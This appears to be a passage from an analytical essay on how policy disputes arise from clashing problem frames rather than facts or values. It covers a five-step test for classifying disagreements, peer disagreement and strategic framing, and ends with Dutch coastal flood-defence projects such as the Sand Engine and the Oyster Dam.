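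Other people clash even though they share the same values. A traffic engineer and a police chief both want fewer deaths on a certain road, and they accept the same record of crashes. The engineer sees the problem as a bend that is too tight, while the police chief sees it as drivers going too fast. Both are right, since either a gentler bend or a lower speed would have kept the cars on the road. But they will order different studies and propose different remedies. If someone persuades them to ask which measure would save more lives for the money, their disagreement becomes an ordinary question of fact. But neither was asking that question before, and discussing their values would not have led them to it.

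Values often influence which question a person asks, but so do professional training and the part of the situation the person can change. Johansen and Rausand call ambiguity contextual when people start from different premises or boundaries and arrive at different but legitimate descriptions of a risk. They call it normative when the values involved conflict or are inconsistent, and they treat this as a special variant of contextual ambiguity. A clash of frames is closest to the contextual kind. It may come from a difference in values, as it probably does in the river basin, but the example of the engineer and the police chief shows that it can also arise without one.

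The distinction affects how to respond to a dispute. Johansen and Rausand think contextual ambiguity may be worth keeping because it gives a decision-maker several perspectives on a problem, as long as everyone is clear about the premises behind each. For normative ambiguity, they recommend making the value judgements explicit. A mediator who assumes every clash is about values might spend weeks asking the engineer and the police chief what they care about, when both care about the same things.

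### Disputes about words

A disagreement can also be only about words. In *Pragmatism*, William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk always stays between them. His companions argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that the answer depends on what "going round" means. The man does go round the squirrel if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means passing its side and back, since the squirrel always faces him. Distinguishing these two senses resolves the dispute.

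The philosopher David Chalmers uses this story in *Verbal Disputes* to introduce a definition. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. The people watching the squirrel agree on every movement the man and the squirrel make, and disagree only about what "going round" means. The same sentence can also cause a substantive dispute. If everyone agrees that the man went round some small animal, but they disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, defining "going round" will not settle the dispute.

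A verbal dispute may still have a right answer. Chalmers imagines two people who agree that Sue said something false while believing it to be true. One of them calls this a lie because they mistakenly think any false statement is a lie. That person is wrong about the word and will probably admit it after a little reflection. Relative terms also cause verbal disputes. One person may call a basketball player tall compared with academics, while another denies it because the player isn't tall compared with other basketball players. People who argue about whether a risk is "high" can easily make the same mistake of using different comparisons.

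Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by barring the contested word and checking whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. The farmer and the ecologist agree about the yearly shortfall, but without the word "shortage" they would still want different things done about it. So their dispute isn't wholly verbal, though the word may have made it worse.

Some verbal disputes are worth having. Chalmers says that whether an act counts as "torture" or "terrorism" may be a verbal question at one level, but the answer can greatly change people's attitudes to the act. Disputes over words in laws and contracts can matter too. The inspector and the farmers who dispute the word "illegal" may agree on every fact about a well and still have a fine at stake. Distinguishing two senses of the word would not settle who has to pay.

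The word "wholly" makes the definition strict. It suggests that the disagreement about meaning explains the disagreement about the case. A critic could reply that people instead come to disagree about what "going round" means because they disagree about the squirrel. Chalmers doesn't claim to know whether this objection is correct. He relies on a more modest observation, that the dispute would disappear if the parties agreed on the meaning of the key term. That is enough for practical purposes, and the same kind of "what if" question can help to identify other disputes.

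### A test in five steps

Before applying the test, it helps to describe each party under five headings: the question it is trying to answer, what it does and doesn't take into account, its time horizon, the weights it gives to different consequences, and the probabilities it accepts. Many arguments become clearer at this stage because the parties differ under only one heading. Five questions then distinguish the possible kinds of dispute.

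1. **Are the parties answering the same question?** Each party writes down its question and says what would count as an answer. If the questions differ, the parties may have no dispute at all, because each can go away and act on its own answer. They do have one if a single budget, law or river has to serve them both.
2. **Would shared definitions end the dispute?** The parties restate their positions without the contested words. If they find nothing left to disagree about, the dispute was verbal. This step comes before any comparison of data, because two counts of "illegal wells" mean little if the people counting had different wells in mind.
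3. **Would shared data end it?** The parties suppose that they accept the same measurements and the same probabilities. If they would then reach the same conclusion, the dispute is empirical. They can make this supposition even about next decade's rainfall, which no amount of research will reveal in advance.
4. **Would shared weights end it?** The parties suppose in addition that they agree on how much each consequence matters. If that would bring them together, they have a value disagreement.
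5. **What remains?** If they would still disagree, they differ over the question, the boundary or the time horizon, and they have a clash of frames.

Each step of the test may resolve only part of a real dispute. Two parties might agree on what a word means and on half of the figures, but find that they still weigh values differently and are asking different questions. The test then produces a list of smaller disagreements, which is more useful than a single label for the whole dispute.

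The results also bear on who should decide, and how. Johansen and Rausand outline their own procedure, which they admit is very coarse. If an assessment's ambiguity is mainly linguistic, they suggest rewriting it, after which a responsible manager can decide. If the ambiguity is mainly contextual, they want the manager, experts and the people affected to compare alternative descriptions of the risk together. If it is mainly normative, they suggest using the analysis to start a discussion of preferences and trade-offs. For gaps in knowledge, *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* recommends joint fact-finding, in which the parties investigate a question together. Joint fact-finding works best for disputes that end at the third step.

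Steps two to four of the test rely on people to predict what they would think under hypothetical conditions, and people are not very good at this. Someone may sincerely promise to accept the results of a survey and then find fault with the survey. The answers are therefore better treated as predictions that later events can confirm or refute.

### Two harms and two questions

In this invented example, a budget officer and an ombudsman (an official who handles complaints of unfair treatment) work for the same government. They are discussing two harms, and the cabinet has time to take up only one this month.

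Harm A is a form of unfair treatment that is probably already happening. Both officials put the probability that it is real at 0.9 and agree that, if it is, it affects 1 million people. Harm B is a disaster that might happen in the coming decades. Both put its probability at 0.001 and agree that it would affect 8 billion people.

The budget officer asks which harm affects more people in expectation, and multiplies each probability by the number of people:

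- Harm A: 0.9 × 1 million = 0.9 million
- Harm B: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

On this count, B comes first by a factor of almost nine. The budget officer may not be very confident in a figure like 0.001, but the order would change only if that figure were far too high. The two harms are equal when the probability of B, multiplied by 8 billion, is 0.9 million. The budget officer therefore puts B first as long as its probability is above 0.0001125, or roughly one in 9,000.

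The ombudsman asks who is being wronged now, and puts A first. The probability of B doesn't affect this ranking, because however likely the disaster is, nobody is suffering it yet. A better estimate of that probability is therefore a crux for the budget officer, whose ranking it could reverse, but not for the ombudsman.

With harm A, the positions are reversed. Even if an inquiry proved that the unfair treatment was real, the expected number for A would rise only from 0.9 million to 1 million, still far below 8 million, so the budget officer has no reason to wait for it. The inquiry is decisive for the ombudsman, because if it found that nobody was being treated unfairly, there would be no wrong to put first. The two officials accept the same four numbers, but each would consider the other's preferred research a waste of money.

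Other people could put A first for reasons that have nothing to do with frames. Suppose a sceptical colleague of the budget officer asks the same question but thinks B has a probability of 0.0001. The expected number for B is then 0.8 million, slightly less than for A. Another colleague accepts the original probabilities but gives each person harmed by A 20 times the weight of a person harmed by B, arguing that a government owes more to people it may be failing already. The weighted total is then 18 million for A and 8 million for B. Any weight above about nine would put A first.

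| | Budget officer | Sceptical colleague | Colleague with unequal weights | Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which harm affects more people in expectation? | The same | Which harm is worse in expectation? | Who is being wronged now? |
| Boundary | Present and possible future harms | The same | The same | Wrongs already going on |
| Time horizon | Coming decades | Coming decades | Coming decades | The present |
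| Weights | Everyone equal | Everyone equal | 20 to 1 in favour of people harmed by A | Everyone equal, among those wronged |
| Probability of B | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001, but not used |
| Puts first | B | A | A | A |
| What would reverse the order | A probability of B below about 0.00011 | A probability of B above about 0.00011 | A probability of B above 0.00225 | No probability of B |

The budget officer and the sceptical colleague disagree about facts, and would agree if they shared an estimate of B's probability. The budget officer and the colleague with unequal weights disagree about values, but this colleague still pays attention to evidence about B and would put B first if its probability turned out to be 0.003. Only the ombudsman can ignore the estimate. Three of the four officials recommend the same thing to the cabinet, so a vote would not show how differently they understand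 the problem.

The arithmetic also allows the ombudsman to be described as someone who just has unusual weights and gives people harmed by B a weight of zero. But people normally keep the same values from one question to the next. Suppose the ombudsman joined a committee that prepares for disasters. If the ombudsman counted the 8 billion people like everybody else there, the earlier difference must have come from the question. If the ombudsman still gave them no weight, the two officials would have had a value disagreement all along.

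### Frames that rest on facts

The officials' frames depend partly on the facts. The budget officer ranks the harms by how many people they affect, and perhaps assumes that the government can reduce both equally well. Suppose instead that the same sum would halve the number of people affected by A but reduce the probability of B by only 1 percent. Spending it on A would spare 450,000 people in expectation, and spending it on B would spare 80,000. A budget officer who wants to spare as many people as possible should then put A first and agree with the ombudsman about what to do this month, although for a different reason.

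The ombudsman's frame also rests partly on facts. It may be reasonable to leave B aside if another department is working on it, or if the government can deal with it later. But if engineers discovered that the only effective protection takes 30 years to build and must be started now, the ombudsman might decide that a government that does nothing is already wronging the people it leaves exposed. The discovery would bring B inside the boundary, which a higher probability could not do.

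The Guadiana basin dispute involves similar assumptions. The person who sees a shortage treats the farms' use of water as fixed. If a trial showed that farmers could grow the same crops with a third less water, that premise would be false, and it would be harder to argue that only a larger supply could help. The farmers would still have their claim to the water, so the trial would weaken the frame without refuting it. If the crops failed, the result would matter just as much to the ecologist, who may be counting on farms to use less.

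In mixed cases like these, it helps to ask each party, preferably before the evidence comes in, which factual claims its frame depends on and which of them, if false, would change how it sees the problem. If the farmer says the trial would matter, it is worth running even though the two sides have not agreed on what the problem is. If the farmer gives up one factual claim after another and never changes the conclusion, the claims were probably not what supported it, though a person can have several independent reasons for the same view. Johansen and Rausand warn of cases in which people disguise a conflict of values as a conflict over factual statements. But distrust of the evidence does not prove a hidden motive. The residents of Hemesath and Wenzelburger's flooded city who question the sea-level data may have an interest in the outcome, and the data may also be bad.

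## Is a clash of frames uncertainty at all, and who decides which frames are valid?

Neither the farmer nor the ecologist in the Guadiana basin has any doubt, so it seems odd to call their situation a kind of uncertainty. It is more like a dispute between two neighbours who each feel certain that a hedge stands on their own land. Calling it uncertainty may also do harm if it leads an official to commission another survey when the parties need to bargain.

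### Where the doubt could be

One reply is that the uncertainty belongs to the group. Dewulf had already described ambiguity as a state of society, and Brugnach and Ingram (2012), in *Ambiguity*, use the word for the confusion that several meanings create in a group. A committee can be in a state that none of its members is in. For example, it can be evenly split when every member is certain, or decide within minutes because its members, though all hesitant, lean the same way.

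Being undecided isn't quite the same as being uncertain, though. The 2008 definition counts a clash of frames as uncertainty, but that won't persuade someone who doubts the definition. A better defence is that the split committee is stuck in much the same way as a single planner who lacks crucial information. Without an agreed purpose, it can't say what would count as success, which data to collect, or which of two plans is better value.

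The doubt is easier to find in an official who has listened to everyone and has to choose one plan for the basin. It resembles what philosophers call moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what one ought to do even when the facts are known. But it can arise without any doubt about values, as when an official has to choose between the traffic engineer's view of a dangerous road and the police chief's.

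This reply depends on the official being open to both frames. A water minister who grew up on an irrigated farm may never think about the wetland. The farmer and the ecologist would then clash just as sharply, but nobody would be uncertain. We could call this a case of uncertainty only if we said that all three ought to be less sure than they are.

### Should a rival frame lower one's confidence?

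Philosophers have discussed a similar question under the name of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone as well informed and as good at judging the matter as oneself. In an example by David Christensen, friends at a restaurant agree to split the bill equally. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another, equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. The question is how confident she should remain in her answer.

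On the conciliatory view, which Christensen and Adam Elga defend, she should become much less confident. Suppose each friend gets such sums right 95 percent of the time, independently of the other. The probability that she is right and he is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and the probability of the reverse is the same. The probability that both are wrong is 0.0025. If we assume that two wrong answers would differ, the total probability that they disagree is 0.0975. Given that they disagree, the probability that she is right is 0.0475 divided by 0.0975, so her confidence should fall from 95 percent to about 49 percent.

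On the steadfast view, she may keep her opinion if she reasoned well. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that if $43 is the correct answer, the figures on the bill support it, and her friend's mistake doesn't change that. He later gave the peer's opinion some weight alongside the original evidence. Steadfast philosophers also object that conciliation would make people give up almost every controversial belief, and that its defenders would seem to have to doubt conciliation itself, since capable philosophers reject it.

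The calculation doesn't apply to frames, because it depends on at most one of the two sums being right, so that whatever makes his answer more probable makes hers less probable. But the farms can be short of water while also using more than the basin can bear, so the truth of the ecologist's description is no evidence that the farmer's is false.

The idea of a peer is also hard to apply to a clash of frames. The two diners could compare their records on past restaurant bills. The farmer and the ecologist would first have to agree on what a good record is, since the farmer would count harvests and the ecologist would count birds. Elga noticed a similar problem in politics. Two friends who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither has a neutral way to judge how reliable the other is. He concluded that they need not regard each other as peers, and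 that conciliation therefore requires less of them than it seems to.

But people who hold a frame usually also believe that it leaves out nothing important. This belief can be false, and a sound rival frame is good evidence against it. If the farmer has never thought about the wetland, the ecologist offers a new consideration as well as an opinion, and even a steadfast philosopher agrees that new considerations should count. So the farmer can remain certain that the farms need water while becoming less certain that the water shortage is the whole problem.

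This result is weaker than the second kind of reply needs to cover every case. A farmer who says only "I represent the irrigators, and somebody else can speak for the birds" hasn't claimed to describe the whole problem, so there is no such claim to be less sure of. The argument applies mainly to people who do claim to describe the problem for everybody, such as ministers and expert advisers. It is also about what they should believe, and they may not believe it.

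### Tests for a frame

All of this assumes that the rival frame is sound. The literature on ambiguity describes frames as "valid", "sensible" or "equally plausible", but a critic may suspect that these words mean only that somebody holds the frame. If so, no frame could be mistaken, and a person who saw a cholera outbreak as a punishment for sin would add as much ambiguity as a doctor would.

Donald Schön and Martin Rein worked on this difficulty before Brugnach and colleagues did. *Frame-reflective policy discourse* (Rein and Schön, 1991) argued that some controversies, such as those over welfare and nuclear arms, resist evidence because each side's frame combines facts, values, theories and interests. The parties even disagree about the nature of their disagreement, which one side may call a dispute about facts and the other a dispute about justice. In their view, as Braun explains in *Between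 representation and narration*, a frame also influences what people count as a fact and where they think their interests lie. Residents who call the rebuilding of a district "urban renewal" and those who call it "gentrification" may be talking about the same events, but they identify different problems and culprits.

Schön and Rein did not conclude that every frame is as good as any other. Their book *Frame Reflection* (1994) argues that having to design and run a particular programme sometimes leads people to resolve disputes that seem hopeless in abstract debate. It examines three cases, which its publisher, Hachette Book Group, lists as early retirement in Germany, help for homeless people in Massachusetts, and an experiment with computers in teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Scholten and van Nispen's summary in *Building Bridges Across Frames?*, frame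 reflection requires people first to make explicit the frames they mostly take for granted. They then check whether a frame is consistent with itself and with new evidence, and try to see the situation as the other parties do.

A frame can fail the test of consistency on its own terms. Suppose an ecologist tells farmers who want a water transfer that the basin's supply is a natural limit, and then asks for a transfer to refill the wetland. The ecologist may still be right to care about the wetland, but can't consistently treat the supply as fixed in one case and adjustable in the other.

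Evidence can undermine a frame when the frame includes an expectation. Dutch governments at first treated foreign workers as temporary residents and tried to preserve their cultural identities so that they could return home more easily. Scholten and van Nispen recount that immigration continued and the government eventually redefined the immigrants as permanent minorities. Other frames rest on a causal assumption that few people state. Braun reports the political scientist Mary Hawkesworth's argument that people who frame global poverty as a lack of development assume that its causes lie inside poor countries. If trade rules or foreign debts also keep those countries poor, the frame leaves out part of the cause, and rich countries may also need to change.

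Some frames depend on a metaphor. A planner who calls a poor district "blighted" is comparing it to a diseased plant, and is already inclined to clear it. In a passage quoted in the *Encyclopedia of World Problems* of the Union of International Associations, Schön recommends examining the "disanalogies" as well as the analogies between a familiar description and the actual situation. Unlike a plant, for instance, a district has residents, who may rely on one another and have nowhere else to live.

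Seeing the situation as others do can reveal people whom the frame leaves out. *Operationalizing ambiguity in sustainability science* (Lazurko, Haider and colleagues, 2023) describes a more systematic way to look for them, called boundary critique. The systems theorist Werner Ulrich turned it into a list of questions, including who has a stake in a system, whose knowledge counts, and how improvement is measured. People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they should be. An irrigation department might answer that only permit holders have a stake in the aquifer, but find it hard to say that only they should have one.

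These tests have limits. According to *Challenges to Comprehension Implied by the Logo*, an essay on the website Laetus in Praesens, Schön thought that people who are attached enough to a frame can reconcile it with any evidence. The tests may also favour some people over others. Lazurko and colleagues report the objection that any framework for comparing frames is itself a frame. Demanding consistency, for example, suits people who write reports better than people who pass on what they know in stories.

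A reviewer can avoid part of this problem by judging each frame against its holders' own claims. The Dutch officials had predicted that the workers would leave, and they could see without any outside standard that this hadn't happened. Braun describes a similar tradition of criticism, which compares the values that powerful people proclaim with the policies they pursue. This method doesn't work on frames whose holders have made no checkable claims and see no tension in their own views, but such frames are probably rarer than a relativist would expect.

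A frame can also pass the factual tests and still be a poor basis for judging a policy. The Dutch parliament set up the Blok Committee to find out why immigrant integration had failed. The committee relied heavily on a study of existing research, which found that the policy had been fairly successful, particularly in education and employment. The committee concluded that integration had wholly or partly succeeded, though it credited the people involved more than the policy. Leading politicians rejected the finding because the committee had paid little attention to culture and religion. An accurately measured rise in employment won't satisfy someone who takes "integration" to mean shared norms.

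Scholten and van Nispen think the committee asked too narrow a set of questions. They use policy scholar Frank Fischer's scheme, in which an evaluator asks whether a policy met its goals, whether it suited the situation, what it means for institutions such as the welfare state, and what kind of society it presupposes. The committee focused on the first question and gave some attention to the second. It therefore judged the policy within one frame and became a party to the controversy it was supposed to resolve.

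The tests can eliminate frames but don't rank the ones that pass, so they don't show that two surviving frames are equally plausible, and it is hard to see what could. The original proposal would be easier to defend if it dropped the word "equally" and required only that several frames survive a serious attempt to find something wrong with them.

### Frames chosen for effect

The discussion so far has assumed that people frame problems sincerely. Brugnach and colleagues say they do not distinguish between people's motives for choosing a frame, although many researchers treat framing as a tactic. In media studies, Robert Entman defined framing as making some aspects of a perceived reality more salient to promote a particular definition of a problem, along with its causes and remedies.

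The history of tobacco shows the harm that ignoring motives can do. In 1954, American cigarette companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers claiming that the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was not conclusive, and promised to pay for more research. In 1969, an executive at one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". If a health department in those years had set out to manage ambiguity, it might have recorded two frames, smoking as a cause of disease and smoking as an open scientific question, and invited the companies to help connect them. The companies would have gained the delay they wanted and looked reasonable.

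The department would have misdiagnosed the dispute as well as misplaced its trust. Whether smoking causes cancer is an empirical dispute, and the companies were passing it off as one that nobody could settle yet. Political strategists used the same method on climate change. In a 2002 memo, the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans in the United States to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate, while acknowledging that the scientific debate was closing against them. Asking whether shared data would end a dispute exposes this method fairly well, because an honest party can say what data it would accept, while a party that profits from doubt has a reason to keep asking for more.

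The companies also argued that adults should be free to smoke if they choose. This is a frame in the full sense, since someone who accepts every figure on lung cancer can still see smoking as a question of liberty. Some people who earn nothing from cigarettes see it that way. The companies' motives don't make the frame unsound, just as a lawyer's fee doesn't make the lawyer's argument invalid. The frame could still fail on other grounds, for example if most smokers start as teenagers and become addicted, because "adults who choose" would then describe them badly.

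People can also use a frame strategically for purposes that many would admire. Braun describes Jutta Joachim's study of United Nations population policy. In the 1970s, the governments that controlled the agenda saw population growth in poor countries as a source of political instability. Women's organisations wanted to talk about health and reproductive rights, and made headway by arguing that economic development would suffer unless women took part in it. In 1994, a UN conference in Cairo adopted a programme that gave women's reproductive rights a prominent place. Radical critics had warned that arguing in these terms would reinforce the belief that overpopulation causes poverty, and some later said that the conference had exploited feminism to control population.

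Brugnach and colleagues' neutrality about motives is therefore reasonable when judging whether a frame is sound, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. A mediator who hopes that dialogue will change people's frames needs to know whether changing them would harm their interests, as it would for a company whose sales depend on doubt. Motives also affect how much to trust the evidence a party brings, and whether to treat ten groups with the same view as independent. Brugnach and Ingram recognise this problem in a passage on "Astroturf", or campaigns that pretend to come from ordinary citizens. They write that outside interests can influence supposedly local knowledge in the same way, and that the only remedy is to expose its real source.

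### Whose frame gets a hearing

Brugnach and Ingram are more worried about people whose frames are never considered. They observe that water authorities now invite many more people to take part in planning, but their decisions have changed little. They blame the way experts produce knowledge. Agencies prefer information from people with scientific credentials, rank natural science and economics above other subjects, and give little weight to what people know from experience or tradition. When meanings conflict, agencies usually default to a technical definition of the problem.

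Their example of ambiguity comes from the oil sands of northern Alberta, a major deposit of bitumen, a heavy form of oil. The Canadian and provincial governments see the deposits as a promising source of oil, with access to global markets and possibly jobs for local people. For aboriginal people, the land is a source of food and spiritual life, and they see the expansion of mining as a threat to their nutrition, economy, traditional knowledge, culture and religion. Both sides care about the local economy, but a forecast of new jobs would count only wages and leave out what people now get from the land without buying it.

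The rules of evidence can exclude a frame even when the people who hold it are present. Native American and rural Hispanic communities in the American Southwest had used water for centuries, and their oral histories described how. According to Brugnach and Ingram, they couldn't assert their rights to it because they had no hydrological records of past flows and uses. In northern New Mexico, villagers share irrigation ditches called acequias and clean them together. An economist can price a water right that one family wants to sell, but the sale would also take that family's labour away from the ditch and weaken a community that its members value for more than its crops.

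This is a serious problem for the account of ambiguity, because an analyst can count only the frames that people have been able to express. A basin in which everybody repeats the government's definition of the problem would score as "unanimous clarity" on Dewulf's scale, whether they all agree with it or the dissenters have learned that nobody listens. Lazurko and colleagues add that people tend to see dominant frames as neutral and dismiss marginal ones as political.

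Braun makes a related criticism of *Frame Reflection*. She asks whether resolving a conflict is always good, since a settlement may absorb the people who were pressing for change and leave unequal power in place. In her view, Schön and Rein cared more about showing that reasonable dialogue is possible than about who dominates whom. The radical critics of the Cairo conference would recognise this danger. Still, an unresolved conflict often favours whoever is already in control, as in Alberta, where the mines can keep expanding while the parties disagree.

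Brugnach and Ingram reply from within the account. They treat the neglect of Indigenous frames as a failure to deal with ambiguity, and want the parties to produce knowledge together. But producing knowledge together won't create a neutral forum. Lazurko and colleagues describe an Australian project that based its system for monitoring natural resources on Indigenous methods, which made the system more legitimate to Indigenous rangers but harder for some other scientists, planners and officials to understand.

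Brugnach and Ingram go too far, however, if their argument implies that measurement is just the experts' frame. They say that holders of traditional knowledge don't separate facts from values, and give the example of knowing where fish spawn and judging that nobody should disturb the place. A biologist can check the location without accepting the judgment, and may find that the local people are right and the official map is wrong. Whether mining contaminates the food that people gather in Alberta has to be measured too. Aboriginal people have the most to lose if the answer comes to depend on who is powerful.

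### A narrower claim

A clash of frames is a form of uncertainty when someone has to act for people who hold different frames, several of those frames survive criticism, and nothing yet determines which one to plan from. The same basin can therefore be ambiguous for a water authority that has to serve everyone but not for a court that only has to apply permit law. If the authority has made up its mind and the farmers resist, the two sides are in conflict, and calling that uncertainty adds little.

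No one is in a neutral position to judge which frames are valid. In practice, the official who convenes a discussion usually decides, by choosing whom to invite and what counts as evidence. That official can reasonably reject a frame that rests on a false premise or contradicts itself, but should give the reason publicly so that the people who hold the frame can respond. A short list of remaining frames does not establish that few are valid, because the official may have consulted few people.

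## What happened when frames clashed in real projects, and what helped?

An official who has decided which frames deserve consideration still has to handle the clash between them. Brugnach, De Wulf and colleagues identified five broad strategies for this in *More is not always better* (2011): rational problem solving, persuasion, dialogical learning, negotiation and opposition.

The strategies differ in what they assume about frames, according to *A relational approach to deal with ambiguity in multi-actor governance for sustainability* (Craps and Brugnach, 2015). Rational problem solving and persuasion assume that there is a single right way to frame the problem. Negotiation and opposition assume that several parties each defend their interests with their own frame. Dialogical learning treats the differences between frames as possibilities to explore.

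Suppose a council is considering closing a street to cars. Parents at the local school see the traffic as a danger to children, while shopkeepers fear the closure could hurt their trade.

In **rational problem solving**, experts use models or research to support one frame. The council might commission a traffic study and close the street if the study predicts fewer accidents. The council could defend this decision, but the shopkeepers may not accept it, because the study didn't address their question. In the Upper Guadiana, the authorities backed their limits on pumping with monitoring data, and some groups of farmers ignored the limits anyway, according to Enviweb's *Tackling ambiguity in the management of natural resources*, a summary of the 2011 paper.

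**Persuasion** relies on communication more than proof. The parents might run a campaign, lobby councillors or give talks about road safety to spread their frame. This probably works best on people who have no firm view yet, and less well on shopkeepers who feel lectured.

**Dialogical learning** works only if the participants can question and listen to one another and are open to change. They explore each other's frames, enlarge them and try to join them into a shared one. Methods include a neutral facilitator, role-playing games in which a shopkeeper might play a parent, and group model building, in which people build a model of the problem together. The two groups might come to see the street as a place where people shop on foot, and start working out when vans can deliver. This can produce a frame that everyone recognises, but it takes social skill and a lot of time. In the Guadiana,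 a shared vision was only beginning to emerge after a decade.

In **negotiation**, the parties keep their frames and look for a deal, such as closing the street for an hour at each end of the school day. Brugnach and Ingram distinguish "integrating" negotiations, in which both sides gain, from "distributive" ones, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They recommend negotiation when relations are too hostile for dialogical learning. The likely outcome is an agreement that either side may want to reopen, since neither has changed its mind about the problem.

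**Opposition** means trying to impose a frame or to stop someone else from imposing theirs, through protests, vetoes or refusal to obey the rules. It often follows a history of confrontation. Usually the stronger side wins or nobody can decide anything. For people whom the council never consulted, opposition may be the only way to handle ambiguity.

Craps and Brugnach prefer dialogical learning for complex environmental problems. They argue that bargaining between interest groups helped to create the welfare state but has not kept the economy within the planet's limits. This argument is very broad and is little help in choosing a strategy for a particular river or street.

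### Two projects on the Dutch coast

The most detailed evidence comes from Building with Nature, a Dutch approach to flood defence that uses sand, plants, wind and currents where engineers would once have built a dike. Nobody can predict decades of weather, so uncertainty about nature seemed likely to be the main obstacle to such projects. *Shifting to ecological engineering in flood management* (Van den Hoek, Brugnach and Hoekstra, 2012) examined this expectation for the Sand Engine. Between March and July 2011, contractors deposited 21.5 million cubic metres of sand off the coast of South Holland, nearly twice as much as the whole Dutch coast was supposed to receive in a normal year. Waves, currents and wind were to spread it along the shore over 20 to 50 years.

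The researchers read the main project documents, attended three public meetings and interviewed six people who had managed or advised the project. Van den Hoek (2014), in *Building on uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same study, lists 25 uncertainties: nine cases of unpredictability, five of incomplete knowledge and 11 of ambiguity. Three of these uncertainties worried at least four of the six interviewees, who thought any of the three could end the project. The three uncertainties were about the safety of swimmers and other visitors, the quality of drinking water, and whether anyone would pay for the project and build it at the price on offer. Van den Hoek classed all three as ambiguities.

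*Analysing the cascades of uncertainty in flood defence projects* (Van den Hoek, Brugnach and colleagues, 2014) added a second case, the Oyster Dam. The dam is in the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary whose tidal flats are eroding because a storm surge barrier keeps out fresh sand from the North Sea. The project would place 425,000 cubic metres of sand along two kilometres of the dam to protect it and restore one of the flats. The researchers attended one technical team meeting and one stakeholder meeting. They held 13 interviews with six project actors and ten stakeholders, and three more about safety at the Sand Engine.

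They judged an uncertainty's importance by how much harm it could do to the project and by how many interviews and meetings it came up in. A possible extra cost of €500,000 counted as important harm, for example, while a delay of one day did not. All the uncertainties that scored highest were ambiguities.

The design of the study favoured this result. The interviewers at the Oyster Dam asked people about the topics that were most important to them and had "caused the hardest discussions". People rarely have hard discussions about matters on which they agree, even if they know almost nothing about them. For example, engineers may not know where a sandbank will be in ten years, yet never argue about it. The measure of harm also favoured this result, because delays and cancellations before construction are mostly caused by people rather than by natural events such as storms.

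The Sand Engine interviewers asked more open questions about uncertainty, so the wording can't explain the result there. But all six interviewees in the original study came from the project's side, so the researchers had to work out the opponents' frames from meetings and documents.

The ambiguities were also probably not all clashes of frames. The thesis classes the Sand Engine's effect on the groundwater level as incomplete knowledge but its effect on drinking water quality as ambiguity, although a hydrologist could investigate either. The difference seems to be that two parties disagreed about the effect on drinking water, and people can do that without having different frames.

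Van den Hoek's own analysis of where the ambiguities came from strengthens this doubt. He compared the parties' interests, values, beliefs, backgrounds, experiences and positions of power in five of the disputes. The conflicts were mostly between their beliefs, by which he meant the propositions they held to be true. Their interests did not conflict, and they often shared values. For example, both the project team and its critics felt responsible for people's safety. So some of these ambiguities were probably empirical disputes about what the sand would do.

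### From missing knowledge to disagreement

The 2014 study is more convincing on how different kinds of uncertainty are connected. Climate researchers already spoke of a "cascade of uncertainty", in which a range of global climate predictions goes into a model of a particular coast, the model adds its own errors, and planners then add a safety margin. Van den Hoek and colleagues extended the idea to ambiguity. In their cascades, something unknown or unpredictable about nature leads to further unknowns, until the uncertainty reaches an activity that people care about and they disagree about what it means.

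The researchers began with the ambiguities they had judged most important and traced each one back to other uncertainties, so every cascade necessarily ends in an ambiguity. More informatively, most cascades start with the unpredictable movement of sand and water or with incomplete knowledge of how the project would affect its surroundings.

The drinking-water dispute began with incomplete knowledge. The Sand Engine would extend the coast in front of dunes that hold fresh groundwater. Nobody knew exactly how this would change the groundwater level, and therefore how the water would flow. A change in the flow might make the existing pumps less efficient, and might also carry polluted groundwater from one section of the dunes into the drinking-water supply.

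The local water supplier saw this gap in knowledge as a serious problem, while the project team thought it knew enough to expect no harm. The team was also in a hurry, because it stood to lose its funding if it had no contract with a builder by the end of 2010. The supplier had not taken part in planning the project, so it raised its concerns late. It asked for more research and considered a formal complaint.

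The team gave way and commissioned a groundwater study, which found that the Sand Engine could have significant effects unless the builders took proper measures. The two sides then negotiated and agreed on extensive monitoring, changes to the design of the nearby beach, and a pumping station to preserve the original groundwater table.

Van den Hoek's account of this dispute suggests that research helped resolve it, although his thesis concludes that negotiation and participation did so and that more information did not. Before the study, the team saw no significant problem and would have had little reason to pay for a pumping station. The parties negotiated a remedy only after research had established that one was needed.

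The supplier's power also mattered. The project needed the supplier's cooperation for maintenance and monitoring after construction, and might not have commissioned the study for a weaker critic. But the supplier considered the Sand Engine promising and possibly acceptable after an accurate assessment, so a reassuring result might have ended the dispute without any pumps.

### An agreement without a shared belief

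At the Oyster Dam, the most important cascade began with the weather, and no study could predict the wind. Waves and currents would gradually wear away the new sand, and some of it might drift onto the growers' oyster beds. Oysters can filter some sediment, but too much would suffocate them and the growers would lose money.

The oyster growers were almost certain that the project would harm them, and pointed to an earlier trial in which a mussel bed had suffered minor damage. The project team trusted its experts and the good results of other trials. Mussel growers, who had also objected at first, came to share the team's confidence. The oyster growers stayed away from the meetings the team invited them to, and campaigned against the project through the regional media and politicians. A formal appeal could have delayed the work by at least six months. Each side said it lacked the power to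 overrule the other.

Eventually the two sides met, discarded the original design and developed a new one together. They agreed to monitor the effects. The project also must not harm stakeholders, who would be fully compensated for any unforeseen damage. The growers dropped their opposition, although they still believed the sand could harm the oysters.

Compensation makes this possible because the parties do not have to agree on what will happen. Suppose a grower puts the chance of losing €100,000 at one in two, while an engineer puts it at one in a hundred. A promise to cover the loss is worth €50,000 to the grower, but the engineer expects it to cost only €1,000. The more they disagree, the better the deal looks to both. They only have to agree on how to recognise damage caused by the sand, which is a good reason to monitor it.

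The method has an obvious limit. Money can replace a lost harvest, but not a drowned swimmer.

### When information helps

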